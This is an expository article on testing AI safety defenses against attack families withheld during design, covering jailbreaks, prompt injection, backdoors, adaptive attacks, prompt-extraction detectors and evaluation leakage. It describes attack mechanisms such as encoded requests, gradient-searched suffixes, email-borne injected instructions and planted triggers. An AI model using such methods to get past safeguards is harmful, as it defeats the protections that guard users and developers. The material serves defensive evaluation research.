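# Testing AI safety defenses on attack families withheld during design

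## Why unforeseen failures are hard to test for

An AI safety defense is any method meant to prevent or detect harmful behavior by an AI system. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter incoming text, attach detectors that raise an alarm, or audit a finished model for hidden problems. Testers evaluate a defense by trying to make the system fail and counting how often they succeed.

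Some defenses are also meant to stop failures their designers never foresaw. This is hard to test because somebody has already constructed or noticed every failure that appears in a test. Automated search loosens this restriction a little, since a program that tries thousands of variations can find an attack no person had in mind. But a person still decides what the program can vary and what counts as success, and the search misses failures outside those choices. The AI researcher Chris Olah, in *Interpretability*, his contribution to a 2021 call for research proposals, distinguished known safety problems, which developers can anticipate or easily observe, from unknown ones, "the things we didn't think to test for".

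Unforeseen failures are hard to test for because nobody can deliberately stage a failure that surprises everyone. Testers can only stage failures that surprise the people who designed the defense. They can invent new attacks, or withhold an attack family until the defense is finished. An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, so a defense that has seen one has in effect seen the others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test for image classifiers that included four new attacks, and found that the defenses of the day gave little protection against attacks they had not met in training. Testers have to infer from staged surprises like these how a defense would handle a failure that nobody foresaw.

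### Four kinds of failure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, mentions altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

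*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections, by whose wishes they defeat. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designers, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play story. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, for instance by putting an instruction to send private files elsewhere in an email that the user's assistant reads.

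A backdoor, also called a trojan, is planted by tampering with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted several in an image classifier, some of which made it give a preset wrong label whenever a small patch appeared in the picture. Ordinary test images would never have revealed these backdoors because they don't contain the triggers.

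### How testers keep score

A false alarm is a harmless input that the defense flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacks it catches. Most detectors score each input and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags everything catches every attack. Careful testers therefore fix the false-alarm rate first, say at 1% of harmless inputs, and then report the detection rate at that setting. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a filter that reads a million harmless messages a day stops 10,000 of them.

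AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. It can look respectable when the detector catches nothing. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), researchers trained detectors of malicious network traffic on every attack family but two. On the two missing families one detector reached an AUROC of 0.755, and at its working threshold it caught none of the 159 malicious records. It ranked attacks above harmless traffic more often than not, but never high enough to cross the line. (Of those records, 157 came from a single family, so this is closer to one failure than to two.)

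The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim against the defended system, and it needs to be reported with the number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They point to a published comparison that concluded one method was stronger than another because its attack success rate was 89% rather than 31%, although the first figure came from the best of 392 responses per prompt and the second from single responses.

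### Four claims of rising strength

"The defense works" can mean any of these:

1. It works on new examples of attack families it has already seen.
2. It works on withheld families, which other people made and which played no part in building, tuning or choosing it.
3. It works against attackers who study it.
4. It works against attacks that appear later.

Testers can support the claim about new examples with little more than a random split. They collect attacks, hold some back, build the defense on the rest and test it on the ones they held back. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which evaluates detectors of attacks on AI agents, treats a score from this design as a ceiling because it measures how well the detector fits the collection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how far below that ceiling a detector can fall. He used 18 datasets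 to train classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.997 on fresh prompts from familiar datasets, but 0.912 when he left out one dataset at a time and tested on the missing one. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points. Part of the explanation is that datasets have recognizable formats and wording. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so a detector can do well by learning which datasets contain attacks. The 0.912 should not be read as a score on new attack families, since the remaining datasets may contain the same kind of attack as the withheld one.

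To test a defense on withheld families, testers must first decide what counts as one family, and then keep every trace of it out of the design. The usual leave-one-family-out test rebuilds the defense once for each family, without using that family, and then measures the defense on it. The study of agent attacks did this with seven families and called the result the number relevant to deployment. Defenses sometimes do very well on this test. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector of attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions caught on average 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training, with no false alarms. But there were only four families, all with the same goal, which is little evidence of how the detector would do on a fifth. It also matters that other people made the withheld attacks, because a team that writes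 its own is likely to build into them the same assumptions it built into the defense.

A static attack either existed before the defense or was made without regard to it, while an adaptive attack is built or tuned against that particular defense. All the attacks in the two preceding paragraphs are static. Fomin says his own method measures a shift in the data and leaves worst-case attackers to other tests. To support a claim about attackers who study the defense, testers must give capable people or programs full knowledge of how it works, along with time and computing power. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues used them to bypass 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

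Developers cannot directly test before release whether a defense will hold up against later attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) approximated this test with old data. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and ran it unchanged on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it, and they excluded attacks spread over several messages and attacks found by automated optimization. The increase in misses therefore came from ordinary changes in what people tried. A well-known defense will also face attackers who deliberately study it.

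These claims rise in difficulty, but a harder one does not always imply the easier ones. An image classifier can withstand an attacker who knows every detail of it but can change each pixel only slightly, and still fail when the attacker changes the colors or adds fog instead. Its designers would have tested an adaptive attacker within one attack family and learned little about the others.

### Average case and worst case

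Every step from tested attacks to untested ones rests on one of two inferences. They use the same data and can reach opposite verdicts.

One argument treats the tested families as a sample. If a defense handled most of the families its designers had not seen, it will probably handle most future families too. Like an opinion poll, this inference is vulnerable to problems with how the sample was chosen. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) names three things the inference needs: a test large enough to rule out luck, test inputs that resemble what the system will meet in use, and success that comes from a general property of the system rather than from having learned to pass. Kaur illustrates the need for resemblance with a case in which all the harm comes from inputs that are very rare in testing but make up nearly all of real use. Even a very large test that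 finds no harm would then limit the rate of harm only on inputs like those tested. It would not limit the rate in use without a further assumption linking the two.

Using results on withheld attack families to predict performance on future ones assumes that future families will differ from known ones about as much as known ones differ from each other. There is reason to doubt this, because the known families are those that people happened to find and publish, mostly against earlier systems. New families also appear partly because defenses have closed off the old ones, so tests on known families tend to overstate how well a defense will handle future attacks.

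The other inference is about how the defense performs when an attacker chooses what to send. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines this risk precisely for classifiers. Let x be an input, y its correct label, f the model and ℓ the loss, a number that is large when the model errs. Let N(x) be the set of versions of x the attacker can produce. The risk is then E[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], where the attacker picks the x′ in N(x) with the highest loss and E averages over randomly drawn inputs. Under this definition, an attacker is unforeseen when N(x) contains every version the designers assumed and at least one more. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so the risk measured on the designers' smaller set is never higher than the true risk.

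A high overall detection rate can hide a weakness that attackers later exploit. Suppose a detector faces ten attack families and catches 99% of attacks from nine of them but only 5% from the tenth. Its detection rate averaged over families is 89.6%. If the tenth family makes up one attack in a hundred, the detector catches about 98% of all attacks, and it would be honest to report that figure. But if attackers learn about the tenth family and switch to it, 95% of their attempts will get past the same detector.

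Even a defense's result on the worst family can overstate its robustness. Suppose three attack families each defeat a classifier on 10 of 100 images, with no overlap between the sets of images. The classifier is 90% robust against each family, but an attacker who can choose a family for each image defeats it on 30 images.

Image classification has the longest record of such tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models against attacks that obey different limits on how the pixels may change, and found that robustness averaged over those limits was 11.2 percentage points higher than worst-case robustness. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks 16 models on 180 attacks, using a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, and in the worst case no defense did better than random guessing. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite a broad evaluation of this kind in which the best approach had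 3.30% robustness on its worst attack. They argue that designers should therefore plan for quick repair instead of hoping for one model that withstands all future attacks.

A classifier's average performance on a fair sample is a reasonable guide to accidental failures, because conditions such as fog do not select the images that are hardest to classify. It is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers can search for those images, so the worst case matters more. Testing can show only that the worst case is at least a certain severity. One successful attack is enough to prove this. Failed attacks show only that these attackers did not find a way through with the time and computing power they had.

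### Why threat-agnostic defenses bear the most weight

New examples of known jailbreaks are a fair test of a filter trained on those jailbreaks, because it is only meant to stop attacks of that kind. Designers build a threat-agnostic defense without using examples of the particular failures it is meant to stop. People choose it to stop failures nobody has listed, so its main claimed advantage is the one with the least direct evidence. Good results on familiar attacks are little reason to choose it, because an ordinary filter would have produced them too.

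Casper and colleagues studied a defense of this type called latent adversarial training. It disturbs a model's internal activations during training in whatever way hurts performance most, so that the model learns to perform well despite the disturbance. They tested it on 18 published image attacks not used in training and on eight backdoors they had planted, and scored each method by its trade-off between accuracy on normal images and robustness. On the 18 attacks, its improvement was 68% larger than that of ordinary adversarial training, which disturbs the input. The margin was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the picture. Training included no examples of any of these failures, yet the method's advantage varied from large to almost nothing, so a good result against one unforeseen failure is weak evidence about the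 next. Under some settings, training without examples of the trigger made a language model more susceptible to its backdoor.

Olah hoped researchers could catch problems no tester had thought of by reverse-engineering a network into algorithms people can read. His example was CLIP, a model that links images with text. Researchers who examined it found neurons related to pregnancy, disability, mental health and other protected attributes, at a time when work on bias concentrated on race and gender. This was a real discovery of something few had been looking for, but it does not give a detection rate. Calculating a rate requires the number of problems the analysis missed, and testers know that number only for problems they planted or already knew about.

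## Choosing which attack families to withhold

Before testers can withhold an attack family, they have to decide what counts as one family. They can group attacks by how they work, how they look, which program produced them or the harm requested, and attacks that belong together under one grouping often fall into different families under another. In one 2026 experiment, the designers withheld either six families or none, depending on the grouping.

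### Four ways to group attacks

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in dividing jailbreaks into two types by mechanism, the reason an attack works. Attacks through competing objectives set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Attacks through mismatched generalization put the request into a form, such as an encoding, that appeared in the model's language training but rarely in its safety training. A defense that makes a model refuse despite pressure from instructions may do nothing against an encoded request, because the model may not recognize it as harmful.

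An attack's surface form, meaning what a person would see in the input, is an unreliable guide to its mechanism. When Kang and colleagues built their image attacks, they compared fog scattered at random by a program with fog whose pattern an attacker had optimized against the classifier. Both look like fog, but the random fog barely affected the classifiers, while the optimized fog caused them to make confident errors.

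Grouping by tool is easiest, because collections of attacks are usually labeled with the program that made them. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a jailbreak defense on nine sets of harmful prompts. One set holds plain harmful requests with no attack added, and another holds jailbreaks written by people. Six come from methods called GCG, GCG-M, PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt and GBDA. All six search for a string of text that defeats refusals, using a language model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. The last set comes from PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. Grouping these automated attacks by tool would give seven families, while grouping them by mechanism would give two.

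Testers can also group attacks by the harmful request inside them. Obidov and colleagues drew the requests for all nine sets from the same four public collections, so even attacks new to the defense contained familiar kinds of requests.

The best way to group attacks into families depends on what information the defense uses. A filter that flags unnatural strings of characters learns little from other gradient-based attacks once it has trained on one. Similarly, putting an old request in a new wrapper barely tests a model that has learned to recognize harmful requests regardless of the surrounding text. Testers should find out what the defense responds to and withhold attacks that differ in that respect. Designers of trained defenses often don't know what their defense responds to, in which case testers need to try several groupings and compare the results.

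### Withholding one attack or its whole cluster

AttentionSwitch keeps a language model's weights fixed and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of about a fifth of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. In the main experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained it on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, then tested it on all nine sets and described the remaining six as unseen. But five of those six are gradient-based methods like GCG, and the sixth, PAIR, produces readable text that recasts the request, as the human-written jailbreaks do. The experiment therefore withheld six families if attacks are grouped by tool, but arguably none if they are grouped by mechanism.

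They also trained three smaller versions, each on 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful prompts of a single kind. Their results for each attack make it possible to compare withholding one attack with withholding its relatives too. Averaged over the five language models in the study, these percentages of attacks got past the defense:

| Harmful prompts in training | Five gradient-based attacks other than GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks |
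|---|---|---|---|
| GCG only | 1.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 (same kind as in training) |
| Plain requests only | 3.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| No defense | 25.0 | 51.1 | 42.8 |

If a tester withholds PAIR but leaves the human-written jailbreaks in training, only 1.5% of PAIR's attacks get through. If the tester also withholds the human-written jailbreaks, 6.2% get through after training on plain requests and 7.7% after training on GCG. Withholding PAIR alone would have hidden most of the weakness. The effect is smaller for gradient-based attacks, of which 1.7% get through when training includes GCG and 3.0% when it contains only plain requests.

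Protection can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Training a defense on human-written jailbreaks protected against gradient-based attacks almost as well as training it on GCG did, but training on GCG gave little protection against human-written jailbreaks or PAIR. A tester who checked only the first direction might put human-written jailbreaks and GCG in one family, and would then overestimate how well a defense trained on GCG protects against human-written jailbreaks. These comparisons used small training sets, and two of the five models account for most of the difference on PAIR, though the difference is in the same direction for all five.

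### ImageNet-UA and the strength of attacks

The bottom row of the table shows that undefended models already refused three quarters of the gradient-based attacks but only about half of PAIR's. A defense can therefore score better on one family than on another simply because the first family's attacks are weaker.

Kang and colleagues dealt with this when they built ImageNet-UA, which tests image classifiers against attacks they weren't trained on. All the numbers here come from the 2019 first version, which withholds six attacks. A later version uses more attacks, so its averages aren't comparable.

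At the time, designers mostly trained classifiers on images altered under one of two limits. The L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel, and the L2 limit caps the combined size of all the changes. Kang and colleagues reserved six other attacks for testing and let designers train against anything else, including L∞ and L2 attacks. Of the six, L1 caps the sum of the pixel changes, Elastic warps the image, and JPEG alters its compressed form. The other three add fog, snow or a texture called Gabor noise.

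Each attack has a size setting, and the choice of size can decide the result. A classifier trained against L2 seemed to defend well against small Elastic distortions and failed against large ones. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each attack at six sizes and divided by a reference. For an attack A, their score, Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, is:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

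Acc(A, ε) is the classifier's accuracy under attack A at size ε. ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that a standard classifier reaches under that attack after training against the same attack. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well without having trained on the attack as the standard classifier does after training on it. A classifier that averages 20% accuracy where the reference averages 50% scores 40. To choose the sizes, they started where the reference still does about as well as on unaltered images and stopped where its accuracy falls below 25% or the images begin to confuse people. From that range they took the six sizes whose difficulty best matched the L∞ attack's. The overall result is the plain average over the withheld attacks:

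mUAR = [UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor)] / 6

They trained 48 classifiers on a 100-category subset of the ImageNet picture collection. These are the results for ordinary training and for training against L∞ attacks of increasing size:

| Size of L∞ attack in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR against L∞ | mUAR over the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
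| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to size 4, training against L∞ raised both robustness scores and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points. By the largest size, robustness to L∞ had risen to 88.1, just under its peak, but average robustness to the withheld attacks had fallen to 31.8. A designer who tuned the classifier on the L∞ score alone would have chosen size 16 and lost almost five points of average robustness to the withheld attacks.

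Part of the fall might come from the classifier's 13-point drop in accuracy on ordinary images between sizes 4 and 32. That drop can't explain all of it, because training against the largest L2 attack brought ordinary accuracy even lower, to 68.3%, and the mean over the withheld attacks stayed at 50.5.

The L2 results also show that withholding only a close relative of the training attack can make a defense seem to generalize better than it does. The best L2-trained classifier scored 79.6 against L∞, which was not used in training, so anyone who withheld only L∞ would have reported excellent generalization. But the same classifier averaged 50.7 over the six reserved attacks, about half of what direct training on each attack would have achieved. Even these six include a close relative, L1, which also caps pixel changes, so a mean over the other five would have been a cleaner test of generalization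 to dissimilar attacks.

### A formal definition and what it leaves out

Kang and colleagues defined an unforeseen attack as one the designer did not know about. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* instead uses the condition on sets from the previous section. Let S(x) be the versions of an input x that designers train against, and T(x) the versions the attacker can produce. The attacker is unforeseen if T(x) strictly contains S(x) for almost every input, and foreseen if T(x) lies within S(x).

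The definition makes it possible to say exactly what a withheld family is for. Write L for the worst-case risk defined earlier, and L̂ for the same quantity measured on the training data. The gap between what designers measure and what they will face then splits in two:

L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

A random split of the data estimates L_S − L̂_S, the difference due to new inputs from the same attacker, but it cannot estimate L_T − L_S, the difference due to an attacker with more options than the designers assumed.

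L_T − L_S has a proven upper limit of ρσV, where V measures how far apart two versions of one input can lie in the model's internal features, taking the worst pair in T(x) and averaging over inputs. The constants ρ and σ limit how sharply the loss and the model's final layer can react. Designers can't calculate V without knowing T, so they calculate the same quantity over S and have to assume that a small value over S implies a small value over T. A test on withheld families is one of the few ways to check that assumption.

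Strict containment excludes many of the cases testers care about. For a classifier trained against small pixel changes, an attacker who can only add fog is neither foreseen nor unforeseen, because most small pixel changes aren't fog and most fog isn't a small pixel change. To make fog fit the definition, testers have to imagine an attacker who can use both. The definition also doesn't depend on what anyone knew. An attack that designers knew about and left out of training can count as unforeseen, while an attack nobody had thought of counts as foreseen if it falls within S(x). Nor does the definition measure how far T extends beyond S, which may be by a single version of each input or by a vast number. It covers only attackers who alter the input, so it excludes backdoors planted in the training data.

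Even so, it is useful to check whether the training attack already contains the withheld ones. The researchers point to an earlier defense that was trained on images altered within a limit modeled on human perception, then tested on pixel changes, recoloring and warping as unforeseen attacks. The training attack was stronger than all of these and already covered a large part of them, so most of what looked like generalization to new attacks was robustness to weaker versions of the old one.

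### A leave-one-family-out test with a near-perfect score

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports a 99.98% average for its detector, AdvGuard. How meaningful that average is depends on how different the withheld families were and what the harmless examples looked like.

AdvGuard looks for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions over many messages. It measures how similar each new query is to earlier ones in the session and links it to the closest match if the similarity passes a threshold. Someone who keeps rephrasing a question builds a group of linked queries. Once a group reaches 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether it is unusually large, and a small neural network then evaluates its shape. A separate classifier checks each query on its own.

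Each of the four families is a published attack tool. One paraphrases a request repeatedly, one optimizes queries against stand-in models, one trains an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, and one mutates earlier queries. Their mechanisms are fairly different, but they may be a single family in terms of the information AdvGuard uses, since each tool tends to produce many similar queries.

The designers' own comparisons support this. They tried a crude rule that adds up the similarities within a group and flags the group once the total reaches 0.5. It caught 99.91% of attacks in each of three tests, but it also wrongly flagged 29.5%, 49.6% and 68.6% of the harmless traffic, which came from three collections of ordinary conversations. Almost any rule based on repetition will find these attacks. It is harder to distinguish them from harmless conversations that return to the same subject,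 so the value of the result depends almost entirely on the harmless examples.

The non-attack examples in the leave-one-family-out test are described only as benign prompts, divided among training, tuning and testing. Each round tested about 2,000 completed groups, half of them attacks. In the main experiment, where attacks made up a tenth of a mixed stream, AdvGuard's recall on the same four tools ranged from 91.14% to 100%, with a false alarm rate of up to 3.4%. When a detector does better on withheld families than in its main test, the most likely explanation is that the withheld-family test was easier.

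Two additions would help show whether AdvGuard generalizes or relies on an artifact the attacks share. One is a set of long harmless sessions in which a person revises the same essay or program dozens of times. The designers say this kind of work is likely to cause false alarms, but the conversations they used average between 4 and 13 turns. The other is a set of attacks that extract the instructions in a few queries with little in common. If AdvGuard flags the harmless sessions and misses these attacks, it detects repetition. The designers also cite a benchmark with 14 categories of extraction strategy, which would be a better starting point for defining attack families than four tools.

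### A defense trained on plain harmful requests

The version of AttentionSwitch that Obidov and colleagues trained only on plain harmful requests is a better test, because its training examples included none of the eight attack types. It refused 96.44% of harmful prompts across all nine sets, compared with 96.58% for the version trained on three kinds.

The result looks even better after adjusting for attack strength. The defense cut the success rate of the five gradient-based attacks from 25.0% to 3.0%, so it stopped 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also stopped 88% for PAIR and 87% for human-written jailbreaks, so it appeared weaker against PAIR because PAIR is a stronger attack. The version trained on GCG was less even, stopping 93% of otherwise successful gradient-based attacks and 85% of the others. A defense that responds to the request and ignores the wrapper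 would stop similar shares of different attacks, as this one did across two clusters with different mechanisms.

None of the nine attack sets is built around encoding or translating the request, although Obidov and colleagues mention both as known approaches. If the defense works by responding to a harmful request that the model can read, such attacks are the most likely to defeat it. Obidov and colleagues also tuned the defense's settings on examples that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG. This leak weakens the claim that all eight were new.

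The set of harmless prompts is stronger than in most such tests, with 500 everyday instructions and 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?" The defended models answered 98.5% of the everyday instructions, compared with 99.1% without the defense, and refused 10.3% of the alarming questions, compared with 8.6%. So the defense did not get its results by refusing every request that contains a violent word.

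Zhang and colleagues set several jailbreak detectors to flag about 5% of everyday prompts, then replaced those prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 55% and another's from 5% to 32%, while the rates of others barely changed. A detector tested only on everyday prompts could look excellent just because it had learned to recognize a topic.

Training on plain requests also keeps a defense from succeeding just by reacting to jailbreak wrappers, which it can do when all the harmful training examples have wrappers and the harmless ones don't. Testers can detect this shortcut by putting harmless questions in the same wrappers, such as a cooking question inside a role-play story or followed by a nonsense string. Obidov and colleagues didn't run this control, which matters more for the versions trained on GCG or human-written jailbreaks than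 for the one trained on plain requests. That version could still rely on the source of the data, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and Fomin's experiments showed how easily a classifier learns to tell collections apart. To check for this, testers could withhold one collection and one category of harm, such as malware, along with the attacks.

### A procedure for picking families

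The steps below follow from these cases. The numbers in them are judgments, since no study has compared different ways of choosing families directly.

1. Write down which attacks the defense is meant to stop and what information it uses. If it has a stated blind spot, such as attackers who spread queries over several accounts, leave those attacks out of the score and say so.

2. Label every available attack four ways: by mechanism, surface form, tool and harmful request. Attacks that share a mechanism go into one cluster to start with, however many tools produced them.

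3. Check the clusters by experiment. Train a simple throwaway detector on cluster A and see how many attacks from cluster B it catches, then swap them. If training on A works about as well against B as training on B does, treat B as already seen whenever A is in training. Use a throwaway detector so that the results can't influence the real design.

4. Run every attack against the undefended system. If it rarely succeeds there, strengthen it or drop it, because a defense gets no credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. Report how many successful attacks the defense stops as well as its raw success rate.

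5. Withhold whole clusters. Run the leave-one-family-out test with clusters as the families, and if there are enough, set aside at least two clusters that no version ever sees. With only one set aside, testers can't tell a general weakness from a peculiarity of that cluster. The sample size is the number of clusters, whatever the number of prompts, and a numerical bound on future families needs many more than most studies have.

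6. Choose the clusters to cover a range of distances. Include a near one, such as a new tool with a familiar mechanism. Include a far one that differs from the training attacks in mechanism and surface form, and if possible in the harm requested. Report each separately, because an average would hide a weak result on the far one.

7. Build a harmless counterpart for each withheld cluster that shares its form without its purpose, and add a sample of ordinary use. Then try the crudest rule that could exploit the shared form, such as counting repeated queries or looking for alarming words. If the crude rule does as well as the defense on both the attacks and the harmless counterparts, the families are too easy and the testers should choose again.

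## Keeping the withheld attacks out of the design

A leak is any way that knowledge of a withheld attack family reaches the design. Leaks are easy to miss because designers can use what they know about a family without putting its attacks in the training data.

### Training data

Testers can search the training set for exact copies of test attacks and remove them, so any remaining overlap is usually in shared parts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this kind of overlap in a standard image test, where a classifier trains on handwritten digits at some angles and then has to read digits at a new angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so the classifier has already trained on every test digit at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used different digits for each angle instead. The same problem arises with attacks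 when a harmful request appears in one wrapper in training and in another in the test.

Harmless test examples can also leak into training. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) trained safety classifiers partly on harmless text with unusual formatting, such as forms and chat logs, so that they would not learn to flag formatting. He disclosed that in his first round of experiments, 380 of the 500 harmless formatted texts in the test set were also available for training. One classifier flagged none of the 500, although it wrongly flagged at least 12.6% of ordinary harmless text. A perfect score on one part of a test alongside mediocre scores elsewhere is a typical sign of this kind of leak.

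To keep withheld attacks out of the design, testers should divide the source material before anyone generates attacks from it. Kanwat assigned each request to training, tuning or testing by a number computed from its text, so duplicates always went into the same set. The division has to cover every component of an attack, including filler sentences and harmless examples.

### Settings chosen on test results

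Designers also choose a threshold, a length of training and, in latent adversarial training, which layer to perturb. If they try 20 versions on a withheld family and keep the best, they have used the family to design the defense, even though no version trained on it. Suppose all 20 versions truly catch 80% of the family's attacks, and the designers test each on 100 attacks. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of four percentage points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 87% on average.

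The same bias can make an attack look stronger than it is. Kanwat ran 52 attack families against a safety classifier called Shieldstral, and the strongest got past it on 99.2% of the harmful items it normally flags. An attack that Kanwat had chosen before any test run got past it on 71.7%.

This leak rarely shows in the scores. One warning sign is a paper that lists final settings without explaining how the designers chose them. Another is a paper that uses different settings for each withheld family.

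Researchers in domain generalization have studied this problem closely. They train a model on data from several sources, or domains, such as several hospitals, and test it on a domain that was not in training. In ordinary machine learning, designers choose settings on a sample that resembles the test data, but here they have no such sample. Any way of choosing therefore rests on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings without the test domain. They compared three selection rules:

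- **Training-domain validation.** Designers set aside part of each training domain, pool those parts and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the pool. They assume that the new domain will resemble the old ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** For each candidate setting θ and each of the n training domains, designers train a model without domain i and measure its accuracy on that domain, Accᵢ(θ). They choose the θ with the highest average, [Acc₁(θ) + … + Accₙ(θ)] / n, and retrain on all n domains. They assume that all domains, including the new one, come from a common source.
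- **Test-domain validation, or the oracle.** Designers choose the version that does best on a sample from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid way to compare methods. They included it with a limit of 20 looks per method and a fixed length of training.

They applied the rules to nine methods on seven image datasets, which meant training 45,900 networks. One of the nine was ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training data. The other eight try to do better on new domains. These are accuracies on the test domains, in percent:

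| Selection rule | Ordinary training, average | Best of the other eight, average | Ordinary training on Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Their main result is that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule they used. Ordinary training, done carefully with a larger network and varied training images, also outperformed all previously published results. The last two columns show how choosing on the test domain can affect a result. Colored MNIST is a set of digits whose color predicts the label differently in each domain, and invariant risk minimization is meant to make a model ignore cues that change in this way. On this dataset, it beat ordinary training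 by 11.7 points with the oracle rule but did no better than ordinary training with training-domain validation.

The same rules apply to attack families, with clusters of attacks in place of domains. A designer who uses cross-validation has to nest it inside the leave-one-family-out test, choosing settings again for each withheld cluster using only the remaining clusters. With eight clusters and 20 candidate settings, this means training 8 × 7 × 20 = 1,120 versions to choose the settings, then eight final versions. That is practical for a small detector but usually not for a language model.

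Training-domain validation takes less compute than cross-validation and beat it in these experiments, although Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the difference in average accuracy for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz decline to call it the right rule. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that model versions with high accuracy on training-domain validation often do poorly on the test domain. The risk is probably greater for attacks, because validating on known attacks favors the defense that fits them best. Designers have to rely on some assumption when they choose a selection rule, but they can state the rule in advance so that others can judge it.

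### What the designers have read

Designers who have read about an attack can build a defense against it even if the training data contains no examples of it. For example, a designer who knows that attackers encode requests can add a filter rule for encoded text. Searching the training data will not reveal this leak, and designers cannot be made to forget what they have read. Kang and colleagues reserved six image attacks for testing in 2019, but after they published the attacks, any later designer could have known about them.

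A withheld attack family may have influenced the design if a supposedly general defense has a component that makes sense only against that family. Another sign is that the defense does much better on families published before it was designed than on similar ones published afterward.

The best remedy is to use attacks that the designers cannot have read about, which usually means having other people write new ones. When that isn't possible, designers can list the attacks they knew of, and testers can report those families separately as known but unused. Results on these families are still informative, but they are weaker evidence of how the defense will handle attacks that nobody has thought of.

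### A base model trained on published attacks

Most defenses for language models start from a model that somebody else trained on a large part of the public internet, including papers and forum posts about jailbreaks. The model may therefore already recognize an attack family that the designer withheld from the defense. Testers can check for this by running the withheld attacks on the model before adding the defense. If old published attacks mostly fail while new ones that work the same way succeed, the model has probably learned the old ones.

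ASVspoof, a series of competitions in detecting fake speech, has two sets of rules for the data and models entrants may use. In the closed condition, they may use only the official training data and no pre-trained models, according to *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026). In the open condition, they may also use outside data and pre-trained models that don't overlap with the evaluation data. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, also removed from the evaluation set every speaker who appears in Librispeech, a public speech collection on which entrants' models may have trained.

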